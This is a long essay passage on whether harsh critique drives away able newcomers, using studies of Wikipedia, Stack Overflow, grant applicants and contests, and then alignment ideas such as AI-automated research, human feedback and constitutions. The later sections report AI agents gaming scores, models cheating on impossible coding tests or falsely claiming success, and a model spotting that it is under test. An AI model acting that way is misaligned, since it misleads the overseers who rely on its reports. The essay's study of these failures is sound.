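Experiments can avoid the confound by randomly assigning some newcomers to friendlier treatment. Both groups should then have similar proportions of weak and strong newcomers. The best-known example studied the Teahouse, a Wikipedia forum where experienced editors promptly and politely answer newcomers' questions. Earlier research had compared visitors with people who were invited but didn't visit, and who were probably less interested in Wikipedia to begin with.

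*Teahouse long term new editor retention* (Meta-Wiki, 2015) describes a better test. Researchers sampled 14,766 new editors on 71 days between October 2014 and January 2015, all of whom had registered within the past 48 hours and made at least five edits. Each day, the researchers randomly chose 50 people to receive no invitation to the Teahouse, which gave them a control group of 3,092 after screening. An automatic program invited the other 11,674. The researchers then compared the two full groups, whether or not the invited people ever visited.

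In the early results, invited newcomers were more than 10 percent likelier both to make at least one edit three to four weeks later and to make at least five edits two to six months later. Both results were barely statistically significant (p = 0.048 and 0.031). The researchers had planned six comparisons. If invitations did nothing and the six were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26 percent. The real chance was probably lower because the comparisons weren't independent, since someone who makes five edits has also made one.

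Using a second round of data, Morgan and Halfaker (2018) reported in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* that invitations helped both active and less active newcomers, in the short and long term. The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that other researchers, whose own experiment had turned out differently, suggested the result "might also have been a false positive" because of the number of comparisons.

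Newcomers to Wikipedia loved the Wikipedia Adventure, a tutorial in the form of a game, but a randomised test found no effect on how much they contributed afterwards (Community Data Science Collective, *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia*). This is another reason not to judge a forum by how satisfied its members are.

Few interventions have reliably improved newcomer retention. The Signpost (2024) describes a later paper whose authors knew of only one controlled experiment on English Wikipedia, the Teahouse, that had significantly improved it. It also mentions an experiment on German Wikipedia in which symbolic awards kept more new editors in the long term. Both the Teahouse and the awards gave newcomers something pleasant without making rejections gentler, so even a solid result wouldn't show how many people harsh replies drive away.

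Haiyi Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing criticism itself in *Effects of Peer Feedback on Contribution* (2013), a field experiment on Wikipedia that compared positive, negative, directive and social messages. They found a trade-off between people's effort on the task a message addressed and their general motivation to contribute. Newcomers also responded differently from experienced editors. If the same trade-off holds in alignment, criticism might make the engineer work harder on the panel idea but become less interested in the field, or the reverse.

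### Keeping newcomers from trying too soon

Another way to spare newcomers a painful rejection is to stop them from submitting anything until they know the site. Wikipedia tried this from September 14, 2017 to March 14, 2018, when only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits could create articles directly. Newer users could still write a draft and send it to reviewers. This resembles telling newcomers to alignment to work on other people's proposals before offering their own.

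In *Autoconfirmed article creation trial/Post-trial Research Report*, Warncke-Wang, Kaldari and Horn (2018) studied the first two months of the trial and found no apparent effect on new users' activity or retention. Under the plan in Meta-Wiki's *Autoconfirmed article creation trial*, newcomers would count as surviving if they edited in their fifth week.

This is encouraging for people who want newcomers to study first, but an average over all new accounts could hide a serious loss. To use invented numbers, if 1 new user in 20 wanted to start an article, and the rule drove out half of those who would otherwise have stayed, overall retention might fall only from 4 percent to 3.9 percent. The rule also applied to everyone at once, so there was no control group. Comparing only the people who created articles wouldn't have helped much, because under the new rule they had already made ten edits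 and so were more likely to stay.

Most of the work moved from the people who checked new articles to those who reviewed drafts, who struggled to keep up. One editor objected on the report's Wikipedia discussion page that reviewers were publishing under 2 percent of drafts. Still, 88.8 percent of the editors who voted supported making the rule permanent, according to The Signpost (2018). The rule had left editors with fewer bad articles to delete, and people who had given up during their first four days presumably didn't vote.

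Wikipedia began steering newcomers towards writing drafts first, and infoDOCKET (2014) summarised what the Wikimedia Foundation's researchers found. Articles that started as drafts almost always survived once published. But newcomers seemed to be producing substantially fewer successful articles in total, presumably because so many drafts were waiting for a reviewer. The survival rate alone would have made the change look successful.

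### Questions and code

Stack Overflow's users can downvote a question without giving a reason. They can also close it, which prevents anyone from answering until the asker fixes it. In April 2018 Jay Hanlon, an executive at the company, published a post called *Stack Overflow Isn't Very Welcoming. It's Time for That to Change.* He wrote that too many people, especially newer programmers, found the site hostile or elitist. That August the site began marking people as new contributors for a week after their first post, so that others would go easier on them.

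Denae Ford and colleagues had tried a different approach, described in *"We Don't Do That Here"* (2018). For a month, they sent novices who were about to ask a question to a chat room, where experienced users commented on the draft before anyone else saw it. The mentors helped with things like missing context, code formatting and wording that would annoy regulars. Mentored questions scored 50 percent higher on average than unmentored ones. But novices willing to wait for a mentor may write better questions anyway, and a higher score doesn't mean the person came back.

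Even so, this comes close to what the engineer needs. The mentors could be as critical as they liked, and the novice could fix the problem before losing any votes. But this takes many volunteers, and LessWrong's moderators already have too little time to send every new user a reasoned reply.

Newcomers to open-source projects traditionally make first contact through mailing lists. *Joining Free/Open Source Software Communities* (Jensen et al., 2011) studied eight lists from four projects, including MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. Nearly 80 percent of newcomers' posts got a reply, and newcomers who got one quickly, especially within 48 hours, were more likely to keep participating. The quick replies may have encouraged them, but clear and interesting questions also tend to get faster answers, and the people who write them may be more committed.

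Only 1.5 percent of the replies were rude or hostile. On a list with 1,000 replies to newcomers, that would be about 15 replies, far fewer than the number of newcomers who got no answer. But everyone on the list can read those 15, including people still deciding whether to post, and a study of people who posted can't count those who decided against it.

Rudeness seems to be more common in code review, where programmers check each other's changes before accepting them. Sanuri Gunawardena and colleagues surveyed 93 software practitioners for *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion* (2022). More than half had received vague negative feedback in the past year, and nearly a quarter had received inconsiderate feedback. When asked to imagine receiving constructive or destructive criticism, some were less willing to keep working with the critic after destructive criticism.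 Baron found something similar with students, but both studies measured what people said they would do, not whether they left.

### Commenters who came back angrier

On news sites, negative feedback had nearly the opposite effect. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) analysed 42 million comments on CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. People whose comments were received badly went on to post more than people whose comments were received well, and their later comments were worse. They also became more likely to downvote other people's comments. Praise did not significantly affect how well people wrote.

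Cheng and colleagues dealt with the confound by matching. They trained a program to predict from a comment's wording alone what share of its votes would be positive. They then paired people whose comments had nearly identical predicted scores, but where one comment had been received well and the other badly. They also matched each pair on factors such as how much each person had posted and how well their earlier comments had been received. They then compared the next three comments each person wrote.

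This is a clever way to study people who can't be assigned to groups at random, but it depends on how accurately the program rates quality. Its predictions correlated only weakly (0.22) with the votes that comments received. If it didn't detect something readers disliked, such as a false claim or a sneer, then comments it rated as equal differed in quality, and the people who wrote the worse ones may simply have kept writing worse comments.

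A "negative" reception was also fairly mild. Cheng and colleagues counted a comment as negatively received if it was in the bottom quarter for its site, among comments with at least ten votes. On Breitbart, where readers vote almost everything up, that group included a comment with 24 votes for it and 1 against. On CNN, the cut-off was 73 percent positive. So these results are mostly about a cooler reception than usual, and many people in the negative group hadn't been rejected at all.

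It's not surprising that downvoted commenters argued back while reverted Wikipedia newcomers left. A commenter can write another comment in a minute, and the old one stays up, whereas a reverted editor's work disappears. An alignment newcomer may need months to produce a second idea, but both reactions could easily happen on an alignment forum. The same person might reply angrily to a harsh comment and never write another proposal, and a forum that measured retention by counting comments would count them as retained.

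Commenters who got no feedback were the most likely to leave. The lack of feedback may not be the cause, since people who write dull comments may both get no votes and care less about the site. But the result fits the complaint of the LessWrong user who became reluctant to post after readers mostly ignored a few half-baked ideas.

### Ideas that companies turned down

Companies that ask the public for ideas have to disappoint nearly everyone who submits one, and many never reply. A German grocery chain upset loyal customers this way, according to the business school INSEAD. In *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2019) studied whether newcomers whose first idea wasn't chosen would be more willing to submit another if the organisation told them it had rejected the first.

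A rejection generally strengthened newcomers' relationship with the organisation, especially when it came with an explanation. Replies worked best when they matched the newcomer's own style, so someone who had written in full sentences and formal language got a formal answer.

This study is the closest parallel to a first alignment proposal because it measured whether newcomers offered another idea after an organisation didn't want their first. It suggests that a civil "no" discourages people less than silence does. If so, a researcher who ignores bad proposals to avoid hurting anyone has chosen the worse option. Even a form rejection letter from LessWrong might be better than approving a post that nobody answers.

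But the organisations chose whom to reply to. If they tended to answer people who had promising ideas or already seemed enthusiastic, those people might have returned without a reply. People who suggest products to a company they like also have less at stake than someone hoping for a career in alignment, and a company has a commercial reason to stay polite. The study compared rejection with silence, so it doesn't show what a contemptuous rejection would do.

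According to INSEAD Knowledge, an explanation in the reply helped, but a thorough one apparently helped no more than a thin one. This is awkward for people who think critics should give detailed reasons. People may have wanted a sign that somebody had read their idea, which one sentence could give them.

This is good news for a critic with little time. "I don't think this works, because you'd be training the system to persuade the panel" takes less than a minute to write, and it may do as much as a full page to bring the engineer back, though it may do less to improve the engineer's second idea. Someone who comes back without understanding what was wrong with the panel could easily propose another version of it, and that would have counted as a good outcome in the study.

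## Whether harsh critique selects for thick skin or for ability

Retention figures show how many newcomers come back, but not what kind of people they are. If harsh replies drive people out because of their temperament, the field keeps those who can tolerate rejection, whether or not they're good at alignment. Some of them may tolerate it because they ignore their critics. DirectedEvolution similarly suspected that the ideas that survive would have champions who don't listen.

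The usual reply is that research is mostly failure, so persistence is part of ability. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) opens with a remark by the Nobel laureate Robert Lefkowitz: "Science is 99 percent failure, and that's an optimistic view." Someone who gives up after one curt comment might not have lasted through years of failed ideas anyway. But people can persist with a problem and still dislike rudeness. Hadfield-Menell, for example, stayed away from LessWrong and kept working on AI safety for years.

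### A thousand newcomers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 newcomers, 50 are able, meaning that they could eventually do useful alignment work. Half of the able newcomers are thin-skinned, and so are half of the rest. Harsh replies drive out 60 percent of the thin-skinned and 10 percent of the thick-skinned, regardless of ability. That leaves 650 people, of whom 32.5 are able on average. The able are still 5 percent of the group, but the field has lost 35 percent of them.

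Now suppose the replies drive out just as many able people, but also 60 percent of the weaker newcomers, whatever their temperament. About 413 people remain, and the able share rises to 7.9 percent. The last row of the table assumes that reviewers have time to read proposals from only 400 people, chosen at random.

| | Nobody leaves | Mostly the thin-skinned leave | Mostly the weaker leave |
|---|---|---|---|
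| Newcomers remaining | 1,000 | 650 | 413 |
| Able newcomers remaining | 50 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Able share | 5% | 5% | 7.9% |
| Able newcomers whose proposals reviewers read | 20 | 20 | 31.5 |

If able people are the scarce resource, both kinds of selection are bad, because the field loses 17.5 of them either way. If reviewers' time is scarcer, driving out mostly weaker newcomers can be worthwhile, and in this example it is as long as reviewers can read fewer than 650 proposals. If they can read more than that, they would find more able people by driving nobody away and reading as many proposals as they can.

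Selection by temperament never helps in this example. Reviewers with time for 400 proposals find 20 able people whether or not the thin-skinned have left. A lottery that turned away 35 percent of newcomers would have the same effect without insulting anyone. LessWrong's moderators are short of time, but that justifies harshness only if it drives out weaker people at a higher rate than able ones.

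Defenders of harsh critique could object that the example treats thick skin and ability as unrelated, when they think the two go together. Suppose that 80 percent of the able newcomers are thick-skinned, compared with half of the others. The same replies would then drive out only 10 of the 50 able people, and the able share of those who remain would rise to 6.1 percent. Reviewers with time for 400 proposals would find about 24 able people instead of 20. This improvement is small, given that the example assumes a fairly strong link between thick skin and ability.

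The opposite worry is that harsh critique favors people who ignore valid criticism. If 200 of the 1,000 newcomers ignore it, and all 200 are thick-skinned, their share of the group rises from 20 to about 28 percent after harsh critique drives some of the others away. The forum would then get harder to run, because a larger share of the people its critics address wouldn't listen.

### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

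Wang and colleagues came close to testing this by studying junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for an R01, a research grant that averages about $1.3 million over five years. The NIH mostly funds proposals that score above a threshold, so scientists just above and just below it should be very similar. The researchers compared 561 applicants just above the threshold with 623 just below it and found no significant difference on ten measures, including earlier publications and citations.

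Rejection drove some scientists out of the NIH system. A year later, the share still active in it was about 11 percentage points lower among those who had narrowly missed funding than among those who had narrowly won it. A further analysis, designed to isolate the effect of the funding decision, estimated that one near miss gave a scientist a 12.6 percent chance of disappearing from the system permanently over the next ten years.

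But the near misses who stayed did better work, at least as measured by citations. Over the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were "hits" (among the top 5 percent most cited in their field and year), compared with 13.3 percent for the near winners who stayed. Both groups published about the same number of papers per person over ten years.

The near misses may have done better because rejection taught them something or made them work harder, or because the weaker scientists among them left, which raised the average. To test whether these departures explained the difference, Wang and colleagues removed near winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed those who had published many papers with few hits, which made the remaining near winners look as good as possible, but the near misses still outperformed them.

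A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If 12 percent of a group left and none of them would have written a hit, the average for the rest would rise from 13.3 to about 15.1 percent, assuming everyone publishes equally often. That is still below 16.1 percent.

The scientists' publication records from before the grant decision are more relevant to thick skin. Among both near misses and near winners, those who later left had weaker records than those who stayed, so departures weren't random. Rejection led more people to leave, but the near misses who stayed did not have detectably better earlier records than the near winners who stayed. This is close to what happens in the invented example when the thin-skinned leave. The near misses who stayed may still have been more determined, which publication records may not show.

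### A second look at the survivors

A newer and much larger study casts doubt on the idea that rejection improved anyone. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers more than 100,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. The researchers found the Matthew effect, the tendency for early success to bring more success, across funders. According to the Research on Research Institute's summary, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, the effect came mainly from funded scientists applying more often, not from reviewers favouring them. For an applicant of average quality, the estimated chance of applying again within five years was 36 percent after a success and 29 percent after a rejection.

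Near misses who applied again had higher citation impact in the meantime than near winners who applied again. But the team thinks this is probably a selection effect, because rejected scientists may be more likely to try again if their research has gone well since. Suppose a funder rejects 100 scientists and funds another 100, and 10 in each group go on to do excellent work. In the rejected group, only those 10 reapply. In the funded group, 20 reapply regardless of how their work went, and 2 of them are excellent. All of the rejected scientists who reapply are then excellent, compared with a tenth of the funded ones, even though rejection improved nobody's work.

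Wang and colleagues' adjustment wouldn't fix this. Removing the 10 weakest funded applicants would leave 2 excellent scientists and 8 ordinary ones, compared with 10 excellent ones from the rejected group. In the newer study's comparison of everyone near the funding cutoff, including people who never reapplied, the funded and rejected scientists had similar citation impact afterwards. One of the paper's reviewers read the supplementary results as showing a benefit from early rejection at only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

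Wang and colleagues got the same result when they counted as active anyone who had published at least one paper, so their finding didn't depend entirely on who applied for another grant. Still, the evidence that rejection makes people leave is stronger than the evidence that it improves those who stay. The fact that some newcomers survive harsh critique therefore doesn't show that they learned from it.

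In both studies, the apparent benefit of rejection was among people who had nearly succeeded, and the newer study found little robust evidence of it among applicants in general. Reviewers had judged the near misses' proposals almost good enough, whereas most first alignment proposals aren't close to working. The researchers also didn't measure how polite the reviewers were. Losing a $1.3 million grant does practical damage that a forum comment doesn't, so an applicant might leave because they couldn't pay for a laboratory.

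Vincent Traag, who led the newer study, told RoRI that funders often tell applicants only whether they succeeded. He thinks funders could also tell applicants how close they came and encourage the best of the rejected to try again. A critic could likewise tell the engineer with the approval panel that the idea was better than most, if it was. This would give an able newcomer a reason to stay without making the critique gentler for everyone else.

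### People who stop after losing

Grant records show who left, but hardly anything about their temperament. *Do Women Give Up Competing More Easily?* (Buser and Yuan, 2019) examines how people of similar ability react to the same defeat. It uses the Dutch Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest for secondary school students in which roughly the top 1,000 advance to a second round. Fourth-year students can enter again the next year whatever their score.

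These figures come from a 2016 version of the paper, in which Buser and Yuan analysed 10,004 fourth-year students. Girls who just missed the second round were less likely to enter again than girls who just reached it, while just missing it made little difference to boys. The difference between girls' and boys' reactions was about 10 percentage points close to the cutoff, and 6 or 7 points when the researchers included students further from it.

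The students were only told that they hadn't qualified, so this effect didn't require anyone to be rude. The markers couldn't have been harder on girls, because answers were either right or wrong. A contest that relied on last year's losers coming back would gradually lose more girls than boys of the same ability.

In a laboratory experiment, 188 people added up two-digit numbers and chose how to be paid before each of six rounds. They could take a fixed amount per correct answer, or compete against a random opponent for double the amount or nothing. Among those who competed in the first round and lost, men competed again in an average of 2.6 of the next five rounds and women in 1.1. Winners of both sexes nearly always kept competing.

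The difference was at least as large among people with a better than even chance of winning, who gave up money if they didn't compete. Strong women who lost were more than 55 percentage points less likely to compete afterwards than strong women who won. Strong men hardly changed their behaviour. This comparison included only 55 people, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but it's a clear example of able people leaving for a reason other than ability.

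Participants predicted their own rank before each round. After a loss, men changed their predictions more than women did, yet they competed anyway. This suggests that, at least in this setting, the people who persisted had not ignored the feedback.

Buser and Yuan also ran a version in which a random draw decided who won. In that version, women were no more likely than men to stop taking the gamble after losing. This matters for the argument that research is mostly failure, because someone might carry on after bad luck but withdraw after losing to another person. Alignment researchers need to cope with ideas that don't work, but it isn't obvious that they also need to cope with harsh criticism from strangers.

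However, a random draw isn't much like a failed experiment. Gender is also only a rough guide to temperament, since many women kept competing and some men stopped. The study shows that equally able people can react differently to the same setback, but we can't use it to predict which newcomers to alignment would leave.

### Reviews that insult the author

Silbiger and Stubler (2019), in *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM*, surveyed 1,106 scientists in 46 countries about something closer to harsh critique, unprofessional comments in reviews of papers they had submitted to journals. Their definition covered comments that attacked the author instead of the work, lacked constructive criticism, relied on personal opinion or were cruel. They gave respondents this definition so that people wouldn't count reviews that were harsh but frank and constructive.

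Of those surveyed, 58 percent had received at least one unprofessional review, and most of those had received several. The researchers found no significant difference in how likely various groups were to get one, but the groups described different effects. The estimated chance that a respondent reported no doubt at all about their scientific ability afterwards was:

- 40 percent for white men
- 30 percent for men of colour
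- 23 percent for women and non-binary people of colour
- 20 percent for white women and white non-binary people

Women and non-binary people of colour were also the most likely to report that such reviews had greatly delayed their careers. If these reactions lead people to leave, harshness would change who is in a field even when critics treat everybody alike. In alignment, Wentworth finds that people from different backgrounds start with different ideas, so the field could lose the newcomers whose ideas overlap least with everyone else's.

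The survey can't show that this happens. *Quantifying professionalism in peer review* describes the sample as self-selecting, and people who had received a bad review were probably more likely to take part. Silbiger and Stubler asked for demographic details first, which they acknowledge may have nudged respondents towards stereotypical answers. They also measured how much harm respondents thought they had suffered, not how many papers respondents went on to write. The invitation was sent to scientific mailing lists, so the survey probably missed many people who had left science years earlier, and they matter most here.

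### Selection by easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth gives a competing account of who stays in alignment, in which thick skin hardly matters. He argues that selection favours people who do easy things. Someone who picks a manageable problem soon has results to show, but work on the hardest part of alignment may produce none for years.

Funding can push out newcomers who choose hard problems even if no critic is harsh. Suppose that 100 able newcomers are equally thick-skinned, and that half choose easy problems and half choose hard ones. Each year, 80 percent of those on easy problems produce enough to keep their funding, but only 20 percent of those on hard problems do. After two years, 32 people are left working on easy problems and 2 on hard ones.

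If this account is right, politer replies wouldn't fix the problem, and harsher replies to easy, unimportant work might even help. But harsh critique could also make the problem worse. A proposal to solve alignment gives critics much more to attack than a measurement of a small effect in an existing model, so newcomers who want to avoid a humiliating reply have a good reason to choose the small project.

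The NIH data offer a weak test of whether rejection pushes people towards safer work. Wang and colleagues found little evidence that near misses changed their research direction or wrote more conventional papers than near winners. Near misses were slightly more likely to publish on fashionable topics, but the difference wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard. But these were trained scientists with established subjects, and newcomers to alignment can change direction much more easily.

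Critics of Wentworth's account could also dispute which problems are easy. Quintin Pope thinks people reason badly about alignment without experiments, so he would presumably think a researcher who runs manageable experiments is doing the job properly. If he's right, the selection Wentworth describes would keep the more useful people.

### Who leaves alignment

There seem to be no published figures on who leaves alignment or why. The MATS alumni figures cover only people the program admitted and don't include reasons for leaving. Researchers could survey former newcomers about the replies they received, what they were working on and what they did next. If temperament is the main filter, people who received harsh replies should have left more often than people who received civil replies to similar proposals. If Wentworth is right, people working on hard problems should have left more often,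 whatever replies they received.

Researchers could also apply the near-miss method to ARC's contest by comparing the 24 entries that received honorable mentions with the 24 best entries that received nothing, to see which entrants were still working on alignment. But if about half of each group normally stayed in the field, a comparison that small would reliably detect only a gap of around 40 percentage points or more. Detecting a gap of 12 points, roughly what Wang and colleagues found at the NIH, would take about 270 people in each group.

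## Dismissed proposals that later informed mainstream methods

AI companies now train their models on human feedback, give them written principles and use them to do alignment research. Critics have called versions of all three naive. Opponents of quick rejection can cite these examples in reply to the argument that the ideas harsh critique discourages could be worthless, so the field may lose few useful ideas even if the critique drives out able people.

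Critics may have been right about an idea even if a mainstream method later drew on it. Showing that they were wrong requires a record of someone dismissing the idea for a stated reason, and a later method that overcomes that objection. It also matters whether experts had the same idea, because then it would probably have survived even if every newcomer had given it up.

### Training an AI to help align AI

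Wentworth dismissed this idea in September 2022, when he put it first on his list of newcomers' bad ideas. His main reason, which he gave in a March 2023 post on outsourcing, was that an ignorant client can't tell when the AI's work is useless.

Experts also proposed using AI to do alignment research. In 2022 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suggested building a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses the term for AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and that it would help with everything that comes afterwards.

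Leike later helped to test an early version. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes between the weak teacher and a strong student trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and that student 80 percent, a method that reaches 70 percent scores 0.5.

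Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and got a best score of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. This supports Quintin Pope's complaint that people reason badly about untested ideas, although Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the approaches they expected to fail did fail.

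The agents' methods didn't always work elsewhere. The researchers tried two of them on new tasks. One worked on both mathematics and code, and the other failed on code. When they tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they submitted both possible answers to a test question and watched which one raised their score.

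In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set the more practical task of mitigating ten faults that today's models show, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes. The copies could see each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

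A separate program scored each method on three to five public benchmarks and disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The overall score was the geometric mean of the gains, which multiplies them together and then takes a root, so a method had to improve the model's results on every benchmark to score above zero. For example, gains of 50, 50 and 0 percent have an average of 33 percent but a geometric mean of 0.

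For all ten faults, the top method also improved a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people who had published on one of these faults to propose a method, giving each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human one, on average after about six hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150.

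They also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. If an AI can test hundreds of methods in two days, losing one person's suggestion may not matter much. Variety could still matter, since Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each started from a different broad direction. However, Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving five agents five different human ideas.

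None of this answers Wentworth's objection, because in both experiments people had already decided what counted as success and built a test for it, which his ignorant client can't do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to open-ended research that people find hard to judge, though Anthropic's announcement of the same work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), leaves "well-characterized" out of its title. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from working out what to measure, and says that designing measures is often the hardest part of current empirical work. AI systems have made much more visible progress on running experiments than on designing measures.

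Newcomers were right to say in 2022 that AI could do some alignment research, but anyone who claimed that this would solve alignment still has to explain how people would check the solution.

### Training it on human feedback

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote a magazine column about superintelligent machines. He wrote mainly about politics, but he also sketched a technical solution in which designers would build machines that recognised happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and would reward the machines for producing it. Like many newcomers today, Hibbard was already an established scientist, though the field hardly existed when he offered his idea.

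Yudkowsky objected that Hibbard's AI would cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and wouldn't confuse a person with a picture. He accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason." Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) quotes this reply and tries to refute it.

Yudkowsky's objection was that the training examples were ambiguous, not that the machine would see poorly. If every smile in the examples belongs to a happy person, then "happy person" and "thing shaped like a smile" fit them equally well, and nothing in them shows which one the designers meant. The builder in the SmartVault example had the same problem with the reporter.

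By 2004 Hibbard had a new version in which the machine would first learn what happiness was, with people's agreement as its reward, and then learn to produce it. Yudkowsky applied his counterexample to the agreement signal, imagining tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" When Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation, Yudkowsky answered that, by this standard, he could claim safe AI needed only a computer program and call the choice of program an implementation issue. Both men were irritated, but this was a real round of builder-breaker. Hibbard was still thinking about the problem in 2012, when he published a note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*.

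Specialists developed the method that companies use today. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, published a way to train an AI on human preferences. People compare two examples of the AI's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the AI then trains to score well with that model. The method resembles Hibbard's idea, but there's no sign that it came from his column, and it rewards people's judgments of particular outputs, whereas he wanted to reward happiness itself.

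In 2022, Wentworth listed human feedback among newcomers' bad ideas for solving alignment. OpenAI was already using human feedback on language models, and less than three months later it released ChatGPT, which depended on the technique. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't prove Wentworth wrong, because it doesn't show that human feedback solves alignment.

Hibbard was right that AI systems could learn complicated human concepts from examples, and current models easily distinguish a person from a drawing of a smile. Defenders of Yudkowsky's objection answer that a system can understand what people want and still pursue whatever earned it a reward. For example, if a rater watches a 15-second video and marks whether the people in it seem happy, a convincing fake earns the same reward as real happiness, and a more capable system is better at making them seem happy when they are not.

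Today's models show milder versions of this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites company tests that gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Human feedback may not be the main cause, because companies also reward models for passing automatic tests. But the results show that models trained partly on human feedback still sometimes try to look successful instead of admitting failure.

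### Telling it in plain language to be good

AISafety.info rejects easy solutions such as telling an AI to be friendly. Of its general reasons, the one that fits best here is that everyday language is too unclear to use.

Companies now write such instructions at great length. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles. The model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and developers use its choices for further training in place of some human ratings. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude that explains the reasons behind its guidance. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. *AI #193*, an issue of a weekly newsletter from shortly after the 2026 US midterm elections, reports an update to it. Specialists at AI companies were again the ones who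 turned the idea into a working method.

Language models have made the objection that alignment proposals use vague language much weaker. Someone can ask a chatbot whether it's honest to praise a friend's terrible novel and get a sensible answer without first defining honesty. In 2005, a critic could rightly say that machines couldn't use instructions like "be honest", but that is no longer true.

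Developers train a model to be good rather than just telling it to be, so the document has only as much influence as the training gives it. Chen and colleagues' tests give some idea of that influence. They audited models with Petri, which puts a model in difficult simulated situations to see whether it misbehaves. The released version of Claude Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent across the ten faults. An early version that Claude Sonnet 5 had trained on about 2,400 examples scored 65 percent. These audits try to provoke bad behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, but they leave plenty of room for improvement.

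Naam (2026), in *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, let several models edit the documents that define their principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest and protect people from harm, and put users and society ahead of the company that made it. This is encouraging evidence that models can recognise good principles, but it can't show that they would follow them when doing so meant giving something up.

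### The critics' answer

Critics can accept all of this and still say they were right. They usually claimed that an idea wouldn't work for AI systems far more capable than people, and nobody has such a system to test it on. A method that works well while people can check the results could still fail once they can't.

| Idea | What critics expected to go wrong | What developers have now | What would answer the critics |
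|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps to align AI | People can't recognise good alignment research | Agents that improve scores on tests people designed | Sound research on questions that people can't score |
| Human feedback | The system learns to produce what looks good | Chatbots trained on people's preferences | A system that stays honest when raters can't detect a lie |
| Plain instructions | The words are unclear, or the system doesn't care about them | Constitutions that companies use in training | A system that respects the document's purpose in situations nobody foresaw |

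Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the most careful version of this argument. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI researchers helps show that the next is safe. They assume that the first generation is honest and isn't secretly sabotaging anything, which makes their case harder to argue. They still think the plan could end with people confidently releasing a dangerous system.

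Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can directly measure whether an advanced AI is aligned, because that would mean giving it a chance to do serious harm and seeing what happened. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real system. People are often bad at such judgments. If they reward AI systems for research that looks convincing, training will remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

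AIs doing research may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could infer from the name that it's taking a test. A reviewer checking the statistics might never think to look at the file name.

Somebody then has to combine the studies into an overall judgment, and may make mistakes in doing so. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if there's a 5 percent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, such as that the system can't recognise a test, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5 percent. Copies of one AI model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots, so Bowkis and colleagues expect the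 copies' work to be more closely correlated than work by different people.

Scientists make such mistakes too. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Physicists could be wrong for decades without disaster, but a company that releases a misaligned superintelligence may not get to correct its mistake.

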